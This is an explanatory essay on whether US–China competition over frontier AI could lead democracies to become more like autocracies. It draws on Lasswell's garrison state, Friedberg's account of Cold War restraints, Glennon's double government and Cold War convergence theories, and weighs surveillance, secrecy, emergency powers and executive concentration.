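# AI competition and the convergence of democratic and autocratic states

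## What would it mean for democracies and autocracies to converge?

Democracies and autocracies converge when the differences in how they govern narrow. The United States and China lead the development of frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and both governments treat it as a source of national power. This competition has given some scholars, officials and AI executives a new reason to fear convergence. They worry that democracies trying to stay ahead of an autocratic rival will watch their own citizens more closely, keep more of government secret, steer private industry and rule by emergency measures, and so become more like that rival.

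In *Can democracy survive AI?*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2025) describes a bleak scenario in which the Chinese and American systems end up "similarly centralised" at their citizens' expense. The Chinese Communist Party uses its stores of data, its control of the economy and its surveillance apparatus to strengthen repression. The United States drifts toward a top-down, kleptocratic system in which a small club of technology magnates gains influence over public life. Rivalry plays a surprisingly small part in this account. The change comes mostly from the technology, which gives power to whoever controls the data and the best models, so two states could become alike in this way without competing. The claim that AI makes states more alike is therefore weaker than the claim that AI *rivalry* does, and evidence for one may not support the other.

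### Regime types and backsliding

A regime type classifies a political system by how rulers gain power and what limits them once they have it. Most governments now hold multiparty elections, at least on paper, so holding elections does little to distinguish one regime from another. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) therefore sorts nearly every country since 1900 into four types based on how its institutions work in practice. Closed autocracies, including one-party states such as China, have no multiparty elections for the chief executive or legislature, or none with real competition. Electoral autocracies do hold such elections, but their citizens lack some of the freedoms, such as association or expression, that would make the vote meaningful, according to Our World in Data's guide to the classification. In electoral democracies, elections are free and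 fair, and those freedoms are strong enough for voters to hold rulers to account. Liberal democracies also have courts and a legislature that effectively check the executive, along with individual liberties and the rule of law. Both closed and electoral regimes count as autocracies if their citizens cannot remove their rulers through fair elections.

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic institutions by the people elected to run them. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, a study of sixteen countries, describe it as incremental damage to elections, political rights and liberties, and the checks that other institutions place on the executive. A country that suffers what they call erosion becomes a weaker democracy, while one that undergoes reversion becomes an autocracy. Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the term more broadly, for any state-led weakening or elimination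 of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including by coup. The narrower sense fits the worry about AI better, because the governments in question were elected and are not expected to fall to a coup over AI policy.

Backsliding and convergence can each occur without the other. A democracy may backslide for reasons unrelated to a foreign rival, and it may come to resemble an autocracy in some respect that does not affect its elections or courts.

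### What could change

Five kinds of change run together in most statements of the worry, and a country could undergo some of them without the others.

Surveillance is a government's collection and analysis of information about people, which states did long before AI. According to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), AI increases the speed and scale of surveillance and can automate decisions that once needed human judgment.

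Secrecy means withholding information from legislators, courts and the public, while emergency powers let a government act outside ordinary procedure. The two often occur together. *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Evangelista and Crawford, 2025) reports the economist Linda Bilmes's finding that four successive administrations labelled non-urgent spending on the wars that followed the September 11, 2001 attacks as "emergency" spending. The label let them avoid spending caps. It also made the money harder to trace, because the category was vague and had no defined reporting requirements.

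State direction of industry means that officials, as well as markets, influence which firms grow and what they make. The political economist John Rapley (2025) sees an unusual form of it in the second Trump administration, where a cabinet of successful businesspeople intervenes to reward the companies it expects to succeed in the future. But Rapley also thinks the richest players use the openness of a democratic state to capture it and limit competition, which would make it unclear whether the state is directing industry or being directed by it.

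The remaining element is concentration of power, in which a president or a few companies come to make more of the decisions. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026) focuses on companies and argues that the US government is quickly coming to use its power to serve the AI industry's interests. Haggard and Kaufman, writing about elected autocrats, focus on the executive, which takes control of the legislature and then the courts.

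Some of these changes affect regime type much more than others. Lührmann and colleagues' definition of liberal democracy does not cover industrial policy, so a government could buy shares in every chipmaker in the country and still qualify. Surveillance under warrants from independent judges is also compatible with the definition. Surveillance that no court or legislature can examine damages liberal democracy, as do secrecy and emergency powers when they disable the bodies meant to check the executive. If a president takes over the powers of Congress and the courts, the country no longer meets part of the definition.

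### Which side moves

Knill (2005) reports broad agreement among scholars that convergence is "the tendency of societies to grow more alike". That wording leaves open who does the moving, and an invented scale shows why this matters. Let 0 stand for rule without any limits and 1 for a flawless liberal democracy. A democracy at 0.85 and an autocracy at 0.05 are 0.80 apart. If the democracy falls to 0.70 and the autocracy stays put, the gap shrinks to 0.65. It shrinks to exactly the same 0.65 if the democracy stays at 0.85 and the autocracy rises to 0.20. The two outcomes are equally convergent, and for the people living under them they are close to opposites. (Lührmann and colleagues use a real index that also runs from 0 to 1, on which a country must score above 0.5, among other conditions, to count as a democracy.)

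The gap can also stay the same while people in both states become less free. Suppose the democracy drops to 0.80 and the autocracy drops to 0. The gap is still 0.80, so the two have not converged. But an autocracy that starts at 0.05 can barely fall any further, so any large decline in the democracy will show up as convergence, whatever caused it.

Holzinger and Knill's *Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence* treats the degree, direction and scope of convergence as separate things to measure. Expectations about direction have changed the most. Some Cold War theorists thought that capitalist and communist societies would meet in the middle. Ozturk's *Capitalist Disruptions and the Democratic Retreat* recounts that in the early 1990s many expected the liberal democracies to guide China, and later Russia, toward free markets and democratic government. The fear now is that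 democracies will become less democratic and more like autocracies.

### Four routes from rivalry to similarity

The best-known argument that competitors grow alike comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz reasoned that because states have no world government to protect them, a state that ignores a rival's successful methods puts itself in danger. Competitors therefore copy what seems to have worked, and over time their armies and strategies become much alike. Waltz's example was the Prussian military staff system, which the major continental powers and Japan imitated after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz took as a sign that they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

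States under pressure copy tools and organizations more readily than constitutions. After its defeat by Prussia, France, by then a republic, adopted the Prussian staff system but not the monarchy. Two centuries earlier, Peter the Great had rebuilt Russia on models from the Dutch Republic, but Russia remained an autocracy. Waltz's theory gives no reason to expect democracies to copy an autocracy's politics unless they believe those politics are part of its strength.

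Governments might wrongly believe that a rival's practices help it compete. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, reviewing research on how economic policies spread between countries, found strong support for competition and emulation as causes, but thought that textbook rational learning requires more information than governments have. They studied competition for foreign investment, where investors can sometimes connect a tax or a capital rule directly with their returns. The link between official secrecy and progress in AI, for example, is much less clear, so governments could easily copy a rival's practices just because the rival is doing well.

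A second line of argument does not depend on states imitating each other. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built modern states largely by accident, while trying to beat their competitors. To pay for war, rulers taxed their populations and borrowed from capitalists, which required tax offices, police forces, courts and account keepers. These were also useful against rivals at home. The French national debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion, or some eighteen years of royal revenue, by the death of Louis XIV in 1715. Taxes and debt seldom fell back after a war, because each war raised the minimum level of peacetime revenue and spending, an effect that historians call a ratchet.

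Something like the ratchet has operated recently. Evangelista and Crawford cite the political scientist Sarah Maxey, who found that American support for the post-2001 wars faded while the institutions built to fight them remained. The counterpart in an AI race would be an agency, a classified program or a data-sharing arrangement that outlasts the reason for creating it. The extreme case is Harold Lasswell's "garrison state", in which specialists in violence rule.

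Yet the states in Tilly's history did not all develop the same way. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers made concessions, including guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative institutions. The size of the state also depended on what there was to tax. Prussia, trying to match larger neighbors from a small population, militarized and bureaucratized much of German life, whereas rich, commercial Holland raised high taxes with a remarkably small apparatus. In Holland and Venice, however, oligarchies of the classes that the state protected tended to dominate politics. If the pattern carries over at all, a wealthy country that relies on private firms to compete in AI has more to fear from those firms' political influence than from a vast new bureaucracy. Tilly acknowledged that the essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read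 as describing a mechanism to look for, not as proof that the mechanism is at work.

Leaders who already want more power can also use rivalry as a pretext. Tilly compares governments to racketeers, who create a threat and then charge for protection from it, and observes that governments commonly exaggerate or invent foreign dangers. Haggard and Kaufman allow that a committed democratic government may restrict liberties in a real crisis, but they judge that most leaders in their cases who cited a crisis to justify restrictions were disingenuous, including during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their account, the process starts with domestic political polarization, which helps an autocrat win office and a compliant legislature. The autocrat then gradually removes checks on executive power. Such a leader can cite a foreign rival to justify these steps, but would do much the same without one.

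Finally, democracies and autocracies may converge because all governments may be drawn to the same technology. Holzinger and Knill list "independent problem-solving" among the causes of convergence, meaning that governments facing the same problem separately arrive at the same answer. Carrozza and colleagues describe interest in facial recognition, "safe city" platforms and AI content moderation among governments as different as Myanmar's military junta and those of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. They suggest that ruling elites in these countries share a desire for more control over their populations. A camera network linked to a national identity database is also hard to remove once it exists, even after a change of government. But China actively exports such systems, so governments that adopt them may not be acting quite independently. Using the same equipment also need not produce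 the same politics. Recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise under some of the heaviest digital surveillance anywhere, and Carrozza and colleagues conclude that the effects of AI depend heavily on the institutions already in place.

### Telling rivalry from other causes

Several of these routes can lead states to adopt the same law or install the same camera, so similarity alone cannot show that AI rivalry was the cause. Four checks help determine whether it was.

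The simplest test is whether the change followed the rivalry. Congress's 2001 authorization for military force enabled warrantless wiretaps by the National Security Agency, and competition with China over AI cannot have caused those. But a change that did follow the rivalry could still have other causes. Evangelista and Crawford note that the quality of American democracy declined during more than twenty years of war, but also that political scientists blame economic inequality, polarization, a narrower idea of who belongs to the nation and the growth of executive authority. All of these were present in the same years.

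The next question is whether decision-makers gave rivalry as their reason and whether their actions fit it. Both must be checked because Haggard and Kaufman often found such reasons to be false. A government that claims new powers over advanced chips to slow a competitor, and then uses them on chips, has acted consistently with its stated reason. If it uses them to punish a critical newspaper, the stated reason explains very little. Mixed motives are common, and an administration can include both people who sincerely fear China and people who find that fear convenient.

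Comparing policy areas within one country helps separate the effects of AI rivalry from those of broader domestic causes. Chips, frontier models and military computing are heavily exposed to the AI race, while electoral districting and immigration courts are barely exposed. If rivalry is the cause, power should move toward the executive faster in the exposed areas. A similar pace in every area would make a broader domestic cause more likely.

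The remaining check is whether democracies less involved in the race changed less. Waltz explained the refusal of Britain and the United States to copy the Prussian staff system in this way, by their smaller part in the competition. Competition looks doubtful as an explanation for surveillance, because the governments of Sri Lanka and the Philippines also want the cameras, and those countries are hardly contenders in frontier AI. The comparison is never clean, however, because American allies adopt American technology and come under American pressure, so a race may affect a democracy that has not entered it.

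A change due to copying or war preparation should do well on all four checks. A pretext will usually pass the checks on timing and stated reasons but fail the one on how the leader used the power. If the change comes from the technology's appeal to all governments, similar changes will appear in countries that are not racing. The hard cases are those where rivalry prolonged or expanded something that began for other reasons. For example, legislators might now renew a surveillance program from 2001 with China in mind, in which case rivalry helped the program survive but did not create it.

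## Does lasting danger turn a democracy into a garrison state?

The political scientist Harold Lasswell introduced the garrison state, which he contrasted with the "civilian state", in a 1937 essay on the conflict between Japan and China. He set out the idea in full four years later in *The Garrison State*. Specialists in violence, above all soldiers, would become the most powerful group in society, which had not yet happened in any country with modern technology.

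Lasswell called the garrison state a "developmental construct", meaning a picture of a whole future society that its author imagines and then checks against knowledge of the past. Extending a population curve, by contrast, projects only a single trend. Lasswell thought the garrison state probable but not inevitable, and wanted readers to judge how likely it was compared with other possible futures. He meant the construct to help researchers who cared about democracy decide what to study while there was still time. No single event could refute a claim this cautious, but the mechanism behind it is specific enough to examine.

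Lasswell's argument starts with air power. In earlier wars soldiers took the risks while civilians supplied them from relative safety, but bombers exposed both to attack. Lasswell called this the "socialization of danger". Those in charge of a nation's defense then had to think about factories, incomes and morale as well as armies. Officers would learn to manage production, personnel and public relations, and they would replace the businessman, Lasswell's "specialist on bargaining", as the dominant figure in society.

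Lasswell thought the new rulers could not rely on force alone, because workers can easily sabotage a modern assembly line. He also expected heavy propaganda, a universal duty to work and a narrower spread of incomes. Unskilled workers and suspected opponents would do compulsory labor. War scares would persuade everyone else to go without consumer goods, and when the scares lost their effect, the rulers would feel the need for real bloodshed.

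Plebiscites, which encourage only unanimous shows of support, would replace elections. Legislatures would vanish or meet only briefly each year to ratify the leadership's decisions. But the language of democracy would probably remain in use. Lasswell distinguished "instrumental" democracy, in which power is widely dispersed, from "mystic" democracy, in which a few rulers speak in the name of the people.

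Lasswell revised the hypothesis in 1962. According to *The Garrison State in America* (Fitch, 1985), the garrison state in the revised version keeps many of the outward forms of democracy while power passes to an elite of military officers and militarized civilians. This version is easier to imagine in the United States but harder to check, because finding out whether a legislature still decides anything takes much more work than seeing whether it has closed.

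Fitch reasoned that a garrison state requires high expectations of violence, and used a content analysis of presidents' State of the Union messages to trace how those expectations changed. This method suits the first step in Lasswell's mechanism, the sense of danger, but it cannot show whether the later steps followed. Congress and the courts may keep their powers even when a president talks constantly of war, and the security agencies may grow even when a president hardly mentions it.

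By the 1980s some scholars thought events had contradicted Lasswell. Nechemias, in *Lasswell Panelists Consider Integrity of Democracies When Defense Dominates*, reports on a 1986 symposium at which Yehezkel Dror argued that warlike tension had not transformed any democratic society. He conceded that a class of experts in violence had gained influence in intelligence, defense and crisis management. The other panelist, Richard Rosecrance, saw nothing like a garrison state anywhere in the world. Some scholars apply the term to the Soviet Union, but it was an autocracy long before the Cold War, so it is not an example of a democracy becoming a garrison state.

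### Friedberg's account of the Cold War

The United States after 1945 comes close to the situation Lasswell had in mind. It was a democracy that faced a dangerous rival for more than forty years, and the weapons were far more destructive than the bombers of 1941. Yet it did not become a garrison state. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg first took up the question of why in a 1992 article, and he developed his explanation in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). The book examines five mechanisms for turning a society's resources into military power. Two extract money and manpower, and the other three direct resources toward arms production, military research and the industries that support defense. Between 1945 and about 1961, influential people proposed more demanding versions of all five, and Friedberg tries to explain why those proposals failed.

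Taxes and spending are the easiest to measure. In *Fortress America*, a review of the book in the Washington Examiner, the historian Victor Davis Hanson reports that military spending stayed below 10 percent of gross national product through the 1950s and 1960s, apart from spikes during the Korean War, the Sputnik crisis and Vietnam. Defense spending was about 14 percent of gross domestic product in 1953, during the Korean spike, compared with more than a third at the height of the Second World War. It was about 9 percent in 1968, 6 percent in the mid-1980s and 3 percent in 2000. The federal government cut taxes as often as it raised them, and Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy all trimmed the military's requests for new weapons, often against fierce opposition in Congress.

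Conscription also shrank. The draft took 6 percent of eligible young men in 1953 and less than 0.5 percent by 1960, and it ended in 1973. Truman repeatedly asked for universal military training, a more demanding alternative that would have given nearly every young man a period of instruction, but Congress never put it into effect.

Planners also wanted to move factories away from the cities that Soviet bombers were likely to attack. This "industrial dispersal" would have given federal officials a say in where companies built. Local resistance blocked the larger schemes, and the program had faded by the late 1950s, according to *Civil-Military Relations* (Petersen, 2003), university course notes that summarize Friedberg's 1992 article. High tariffs to protect arms makers were also rare.

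In arms production, the state's role shrank. The government bought a larger share of its weapons from private suppliers than ever before, according to the Washington Examiner review, and often preferred their designs to those of its own arsenals. The M-16 rifle and the Pershing missile were private products, and the navy's own yards gradually built a smaller share of its ships. The government gave military research to universities and private laboratories, which competed for the work. In the 1992 article, Friedberg called the result a "contract state", one that pays private suppliers for most of what it needs.

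Hanson objects that a firm dependent on government research contracts, with retired officers as its salesmen, may be private in little more than name. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also showed that a government program could produce a decisive weapon. But Friedberg's claim is about degree. Officials could have built a Soviet-style system of state arsenals and central plans, and the system they built was far from that.

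### Why the restraints held

Friedberg gives most weight to institutions and ideas. The Constitution divides power between the president and Congress, so proposals for a stronger central state had to get past several bodies that could block them. Americans were also suspicious of state power, and being called a "statist" was politically damaging in the early Cold War. Many officials sincerely shared this suspicion, which Friedberg finds unusual because national leaders elsewhere have tended to be among the keenest state-builders. Two Eisenhower appointees, Charles Wilson at the Defense Department and Rowland Hughes at the budget bureau, repeatedly shelved proposals for government control of industry.

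Interest groups also matter in Friedberg's account, though he does not idealize them. Some southern Democrats who defended states' rights were also racists, and some midwestern Republicans who wanted lower taxes were isolationists. Friedberg thinks that if the most determined opponents of state power had won outright, the consequences for the United States and its allies could have been catastrophic.

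The division of powers did not always work as the theory suggests. In fights over weapons budgets, presidents often held spending down while members of Congress wanted more. *The American Warfare State* argues that legislators have good reason to support military spending because it serves widely shared economic interests without imposing much on most people. The forces they pay for allow presidents to use force independently, an outcome no one planned. Congress can therefore be a much stronger obstacle to a draft, which takes something from constituents, than to a weapons program, which often brings them jobs.

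Fear of a garrison state was itself a restraint. NSC-68, the Truman administration's 1950 paper on containment strategy, warned that Soviet gains might tempt Americans to defend themselves with "a regimented system" that would corrupt national morale. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021) traces the same reasoning back to Woodrow Wilson, who argued in 1919 that a United States outside the League of Nations would have to arm itself permanently. Both NSC-68 and Wilson presented limited militarization now as the way to avoid much more of it later. According to the foreign policy scholar Preble, Eisenhower thought security depended on economic as well as military strength, and that excessive military spending would undermine it. If such fears did restrain the state, Lasswell's construct may have failed as a prediction partly because politicians took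 the danger seriously.

The strongest competing explanation is technological. The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested that nuclear weapons allowed a weak government to have the world's most formidable military force. A country that deters attack by threatening devastating retaliation does not need to prepare millions of soldiers and a whole economy for years of fighting. The 1992 article itself stresses that the case for mass manpower and industrial planning weakened as Eisenhower moved toward nuclear retaliation and planned for a short war.

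Friedberg replies that deterrence was a choice. Other strategies with serious backing would also have made sense in a nuclear world, and each would have needed a far stronger state. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and still mobilized on a huge scale, so the bomb does not by itself produce a small state. The comparison is weaker evidence that anti-statism kept the American state small, because the two countries also differed in wealth, recent history and geography. Petersen asks whether the United States would have stayed the same if the Soviet Union had been in Canada's place. The question is fair because Friedberg himself credits distance from Europe's wars with letting the United States do without a strong central state for its first century and a half.

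### The case that a national security state arose

Other historians see a transformation in the same years. Hogan (1998), in *A Cross of Iron*, describes how both sides in the debates of the Truman years understood that the country's first peacetime national security state was forming, and how both feared a slide toward a garrison state. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, Hogan concedes that the outcome could have been much worse, but lists the harms: less money for housing and education, military influence in civilian affairs, persistent deficits and "an increasingly imperial presidency".

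Hogan and Friedberg disagree more about the baseline than about the facts. Friedberg accepts that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but he measures it against the plans that officials rejected, and almost any outcome looks restrained next to those. Hogan measures it against earlier peacetime practice, and by that standard the change was enormous. Anyone judging the effects of AI rivalry will face the same choice, because a government can reject the most drastic proposals and still gain new powers.

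Some of the growth may not be due to the Cold War. Andrew Preston argues in *Total Defense* that Franklin Roosevelt's domestic reforms laid the groundwork for the national security state, according to Neiberg's (2026) notice in *Book Review*. If Preston is right, part of the growth that looks like an effect of foreign danger began before that danger.

Friedberg's book is mainly about how the government raised and directed resources, and he expressly sets aside the Cold War's effects on domestic politics and law. A state could pass all his tests, with low taxes, no draft and private arms makers, and still have intelligence agencies under no outside control.

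The legal scholar Michael Glennon believes roughly this has happened in the United States. His *National Security and Double Government* (2014) borrows from Walter Bagehot, the Victorian journalist who argued that Britain had "dignified" institutions for show, such as the monarchy, and "efficient" ones that governed. Glennon argues that in American national security, Congress, the courts and the presidency have become the dignified institutions, while several hundred officials who manage the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make policy. He calls these officials the "Trumanite network", after the president who signed the National Security Act of 1947, which created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council. In an interview for Tufts Now's *Shadow Government* (2014), he added that the congressional reforms of the 1970s had gradually eroded.

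The main evidence is continuity between two very different presidents. Barack Obama campaigned against much of George W. Bush's security policy and then kept most of it. The Obama administration ended torture but continued broad National Security Agency surveillance and greatly increased drone strikes in Pakistan. In its first term, it prosecuted leakers eight times under the 1917 Espionage Act, compared with three times in the previous ninety-two years.

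Continuity may have other explanations. A new president may see secret intelligence and change their mind, or may fear being blamed for an attack. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* finds the theory only partly correct, because the White House clearly led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Later events make it even harder to call presidential control "nominal". Evangelista and Crawford describe a second Trump administration that centralized power, defied Congress and the courts, and dismantled or hobbled much of the federal bureaucracy. Only the parts responsible for security seemed immune. Glennon appears to have been right that these agencies are unusually secure, but to have underestimated how easily a determined president could take charge of the executive branch. A strong security apparatus may be more dangerous under firm presidential control than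 when it operates independently.

Scholars also disagree about whether war does lasting damage to democracy. Stephen Rockwell, in Evangelista and Crawford's collection, points out that the United States fought almost continually in the nineteenth century, largely through unelected officials, and argues that this helped maintain and even expand freedom. But many of those wars were campaigns against Indigenous peoples, so the claim depends heavily on whose freedom is counted. In another essay in the collection, *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States*, Lieberman (2025) finds that armed force used at home served democracy in only two periods, after the Civil War and after the Second World War, when federal troops enforced civil rights. More often, the government used force against strikers and antiwar activists, or failed to stop democratic decline.

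Comparing countries would help answer this question, as it would with AI. The Graduate Institute's *Garrison State Project*, led by David Sylvan from 2015 to 2019, set out to examine seven democracies, large and small, allied and neutral, over almost seventy years. If security agencies grew and escaped oversight just as much in the neutral countries, superpower rivalry would be a weaker explanation. Sylvan's team found these changes very hard to measure. Many records are secret, and governments often hide intelligence budgets among other items, so even spending figures are a poor guide.

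### What changes when the technology is private

The restraints Friedberg describes worked because military power was expensive and needed many people. To get it, the government had to ask taxpayers for money, young men for their time and companies for their factories, and each request gave someone a chance to refuse. Frontier AI removes some of those chances, because private companies have developed it largely with investors' money and for civilian customers, and a small staff can operate a model once it exists.

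The need to raise taxes was already a weak restraint. Texas National Security Review's *How Are America's Wars Financed?* (2019), a roundtable on war finance, notes that Americans have felt less compelled to pay for conflicts since the Second World War. Governments can borrow, and the "emergency" label on spending after 2001 made the cost harder to see. With AI, the state can also buy access to a system whose development others have funded, which requires no new tax and may take only a modest line in an agency's budget. The restraint would return if the government built its own frontier models, because the chips and electricity would be expensive.

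Conscription matters even less. An analyst with an AI system can search records that once took a whole department, so a government could expand surveillance without drafting or even hiring many people. Citizens would be spared a burden but would also lose a source of influence. Evangelista and Crawford cite work by Elizabeth Kier and Ronald Krebs, who find that the effects of war on democracy are varied and sometimes good. Women won the vote in return for their support in the First World War, and mass mobilization in both world wars helped minorities and workers to gain rights. A government that needs few people to fight or produce has less reason to offer them anything in return. Dror's remedy for the garrison state was universal military service, so that the people who defend a country would not grow apart from those who pay for it, but conscripts would probably have little to do in a contest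 over AI models.

Much of Lasswell's picture no longer applies, for the same reason. His military rulers needed propaganda, more equal incomes and a duty to work because thousands of skilled workers could stop the assembly lines. If AI systems take over more of the work, rulers will have fewer people to persuade and fewer who could sabotage them. The result would look much less like a garrison state, without labor gangs or marching, but its rulers would depend less on public cooperation than Lasswell's did.

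Private ownership seems to be the most clearly intact restraint. The contract state has survived, and an AI company with millions of civilian customers depends less on the government than a missile maker did, so it can afford to refuse a contract. The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills also makes it harder for a president to seize such a company. But the company's executives are no more accountable to voters than Glennon's security officials are, and they may find cooperation profitable. The government also has fewer suppliers to win over than it did during the Cold War, when research was spread across many universities and laboratories, because only a few companies can build frontier models.

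The separation of powers still protects against anything that needs a new law, such as drafting engineers or creating a national AI laboratory. It does much less when the executive already has the money and authority it needs. Harold Koh, a legal scholar who served in the Obama administration, writes in Evangelista and Crawford's collection that military action under Obama usually relied on special operations, AI and cyberweapons, which the executive can deploy alone. Congress could block universal military training because Truman had to ask for it, but an agency can add an AI model to a program Congress has already funded without making a similar request.

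Anti-statist ideas are the hardest restraint to judge. They made American officials reluctant to own factories or plan production, but the federal government's recent purchases of shares in technology companies suggest that this reluctance has weakened. Even at their strongest, these ideas were objections to large bureaucracies and high taxes. A small agency that rents a powerful model from a private company requires neither, and an anti-statist might even prefer it.

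## Did capitalist and communist societies converge during the Cold War?

Lasswell feared that a long rivalry would turn a democracy into a garrison state. From the late 1950s, more hopeful theories became popular, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would grow alike until they no longer had a reason for conflict. Scholars called these theories collectively "convergence theory", though they gave different causes for much the same result.

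The idea of convergence gained support after Stalin's death in 1953, when the new Soviet leaders closed labor camps, curbed the secret police and tolerated some public criticism. *Political Power*, by the political scientists Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington (1963), describes how believers in convergence took these changes as the start of a lasting liberalization driven by industry. In the most popular versions of the idea, nearly all the change was on the Soviet side.

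### Convergence as a hope

Pitirim Sorokin, a Russian émigré sociologist at Harvard, argued during the Second World War that the Soviet Union would become less repressive as its economy developed, according to the Time essay *Convergence*. He thought the Soviet Union and the United States already resembled each other in psychology, culture and social life. By 1960 he was also arguing that capitalism and communism were both "very defective", and that a mixed, "integral" order would replace them and produce a better type of person. He explained more clearly why people should want this order than why it would come about.

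The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design his country's hydrogen bomb, thought convergence was necessary for survival. In a 1968 essay, which the Council of Europe's *Andrei Sakharov and human rights* reprints in part, he argued that a divided world could not deal with nuclear war, famine or pollution. He wanted the two systems to draw together into a democratic and pluralist society with the good features of each. He predicted that the last stage, including a world government, would fall between 1980 and 2000.

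Sakharov did not expect economic growth alone to bring about convergence. In the essay, he asked the Soviet leadership for a law protecting the press, an amnesty for political prisoners and the repeal of laws that violated human rights. Soviet tanks entered Prague a few months later. In 1972 he still thought convergence was the only way out of the dangers of the time, but he described his forecasts as "more cautious" and put more trust in freedom of conscience.

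The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn doubted that a merger of capitalist and communist societies would preserve the best of both. In a passage quoted in Time's *Solzhenitsyn Resumes the Dialogue*, he asked whether two societies with different vices might instead produce one that was "doubly immoral".

### Convergence through learning and industrial work

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen thought governments would converge because they would learn what worked. Rosefielde's *Convergence Theory* traces the argument to a result in linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. A planner who solves such a problem also obtains an implicit price for each resource. Under ideal conditions, these prices match those of a perfectly competitive market, so a perfect plan and a perfect market lead to the same outcome. The choice between them then depends on which works better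 for a given task. Since real markets sometimes exploit people and real plans waste resources, Tinbergen expected both sides to settle on democratic socialism as a workable second best.

The mathematical result holds only if planners and consumers want the same things. Whether they do depends on whether citizens can remove planners who ignore them, which is a political question. The economist Ota Šik pointed out that a blend of the two systems could also replace democracy with authoritarian rule and the welfare state with Stalinist injustice. Tinbergen's supporters trusted that reason would prevent this in the long run.

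In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), Clark Kerr and colleagues proposed a "logic of industrialism" that applied under any ideology. According to *Convergence Theories*, an encyclopedia survey of this research, they expected every industrial society to need constant retraining, more formal education, a finely divided workforce and large cities. They also expected government to grow, to provide services and administer the "web of rules" that a complex economy requires. The book's last chapter, "Pluralistic Industrialism", listed forces that keep industrial societies different, including existing national institutions, culture and when a country industrialized. Critics nevertheless often treated the book as a prediction of uniformity.

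### Galbraith's argument from technology

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the fullest economic version of the convergence argument in *The New Industrial State* (1967). A 1959 visit to the Soviet Union was one of the book's main inspirations. Galbraith held that an economy is shaped by "the imperatives of technology and organization, not the images of ideology" (quoted in *The New York Review of Books*).

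The argument begins with the long series of operations needed to make an advanced product, which requires a company to commit money and specialized staff well before it has anything to sell. By then, the price of a key part may have risen, or customers may have lost interest. The company therefore tries to replace the market with its own planning by controlling prices, managing its suppliers and using advertising to influence what people buy.

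Only a very large company can do this. *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (Miliband, 1968), a hostile review, quotes Galbraith's figures on how large American companies had become. In 1962 the 500 biggest industrial corporations held well over two-thirds of all manufacturing assets, and in 1960 four corporations accounted for about 22 percent of industrial research spending. Decisions in such companies require the knowledge of many engineers, designers and market analysts, whom Galbraith called the "technostructure". He thought real power had passed to them from the owners, and even from the top managers.

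No company can prevent a depression, and few can afford to develop the most ambitious technology alone. The state therefore keeps up total demand through public spending, most of all on the military, and either pays for risky development or guarantees a market for the result. This makes companies and the state close partners. In his 1966 BBC lecture *The Role of the State*, Galbraith warned that corporations could come to influence public policy through this partnership.

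Soviet industry started from central control but used the same technology as Western industry. Its specialists also needed room to make decisions, and Soviet enterprises were already asking for more freedom from the ministries. Galbraith concluded that the West would move toward planning while the East moved away from central control. He also expected advanced industry to make Soviet society more curious and intellectually freer.

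Much of this reasoning could apply to frontier AI, which requires huge investments and scarce specialists before anyone knows the return. One could argue from this alone, without citing competition with China, that AI companies and governments will grow closer. Galbraith treats rivalry mainly as a reason to keep spending. He regretted the dependence on weapons and proposed the space race as a safer substitute, which he considered nearly ideal for industry's needs. Asked whether the money had better uses, he answered that truth was "subordinate to need and the needed belief". If he was right, an industry's demand for public money helps sustain the rivalry used to justify that spending.

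Several steps in the argument are weak. Miliband cited a *Fortune* study finding that individuals or single families still controlled about 150 of the 500 largest industrial companies, and he saw no evidence that top managers had become figureheads. He also objected that a corporation's plan is nothing like a national plan, because hundreds of companies planning separately do not coordinate with one another. The largest gap is in the Soviet half of the argument, because factory managers can gain the right to choose suppliers without anyone gaining the right to criticize the Communist Party.

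### Why the critics expected politics to stay different

Brzezinski and Huntington accepted that factories, clothes and leisure were becoming more alike, but saw no proof that political systems would follow. Essen under the Nazis had much the same industry as Detroit but a completely different government. Within the Soviet bloc, Poland and Hungary were politically more moderate than the more developed East Germany and Czechoslovakia. A defender of convergence could answer that special historical circumstances explained these cases. Brzezinski and Huntington replied that history should then count in the American and Russian cases too.

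Their own explanation was the order in which society and central political control developed. In the United States, a varied society with independent sources of wealth existed before there was much national coordination, and the political system protected that variety. In the Soviet Union, the party took power first and then built an industrial society to its own design, leaving no independent groups that could force concessions from it. If such a party made people affluent, that might even strengthen its control. They saw a small-scale parallel in the Teamsters, an American union whose leaders had consolidated a rigid hierarchy by winning good benefits for members.

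They also noticed that most predictions of convergence were really predictions of "submergence", in which one system disappears into the other: communists expected the whole world to become communist, while Western theorists expected the Communist Party's monopoly on power to fade and the essentials of democracy to survive. They did not think similarity would bring peace, either. China and the Soviet Union were both communist but bitterly hostile to each other.

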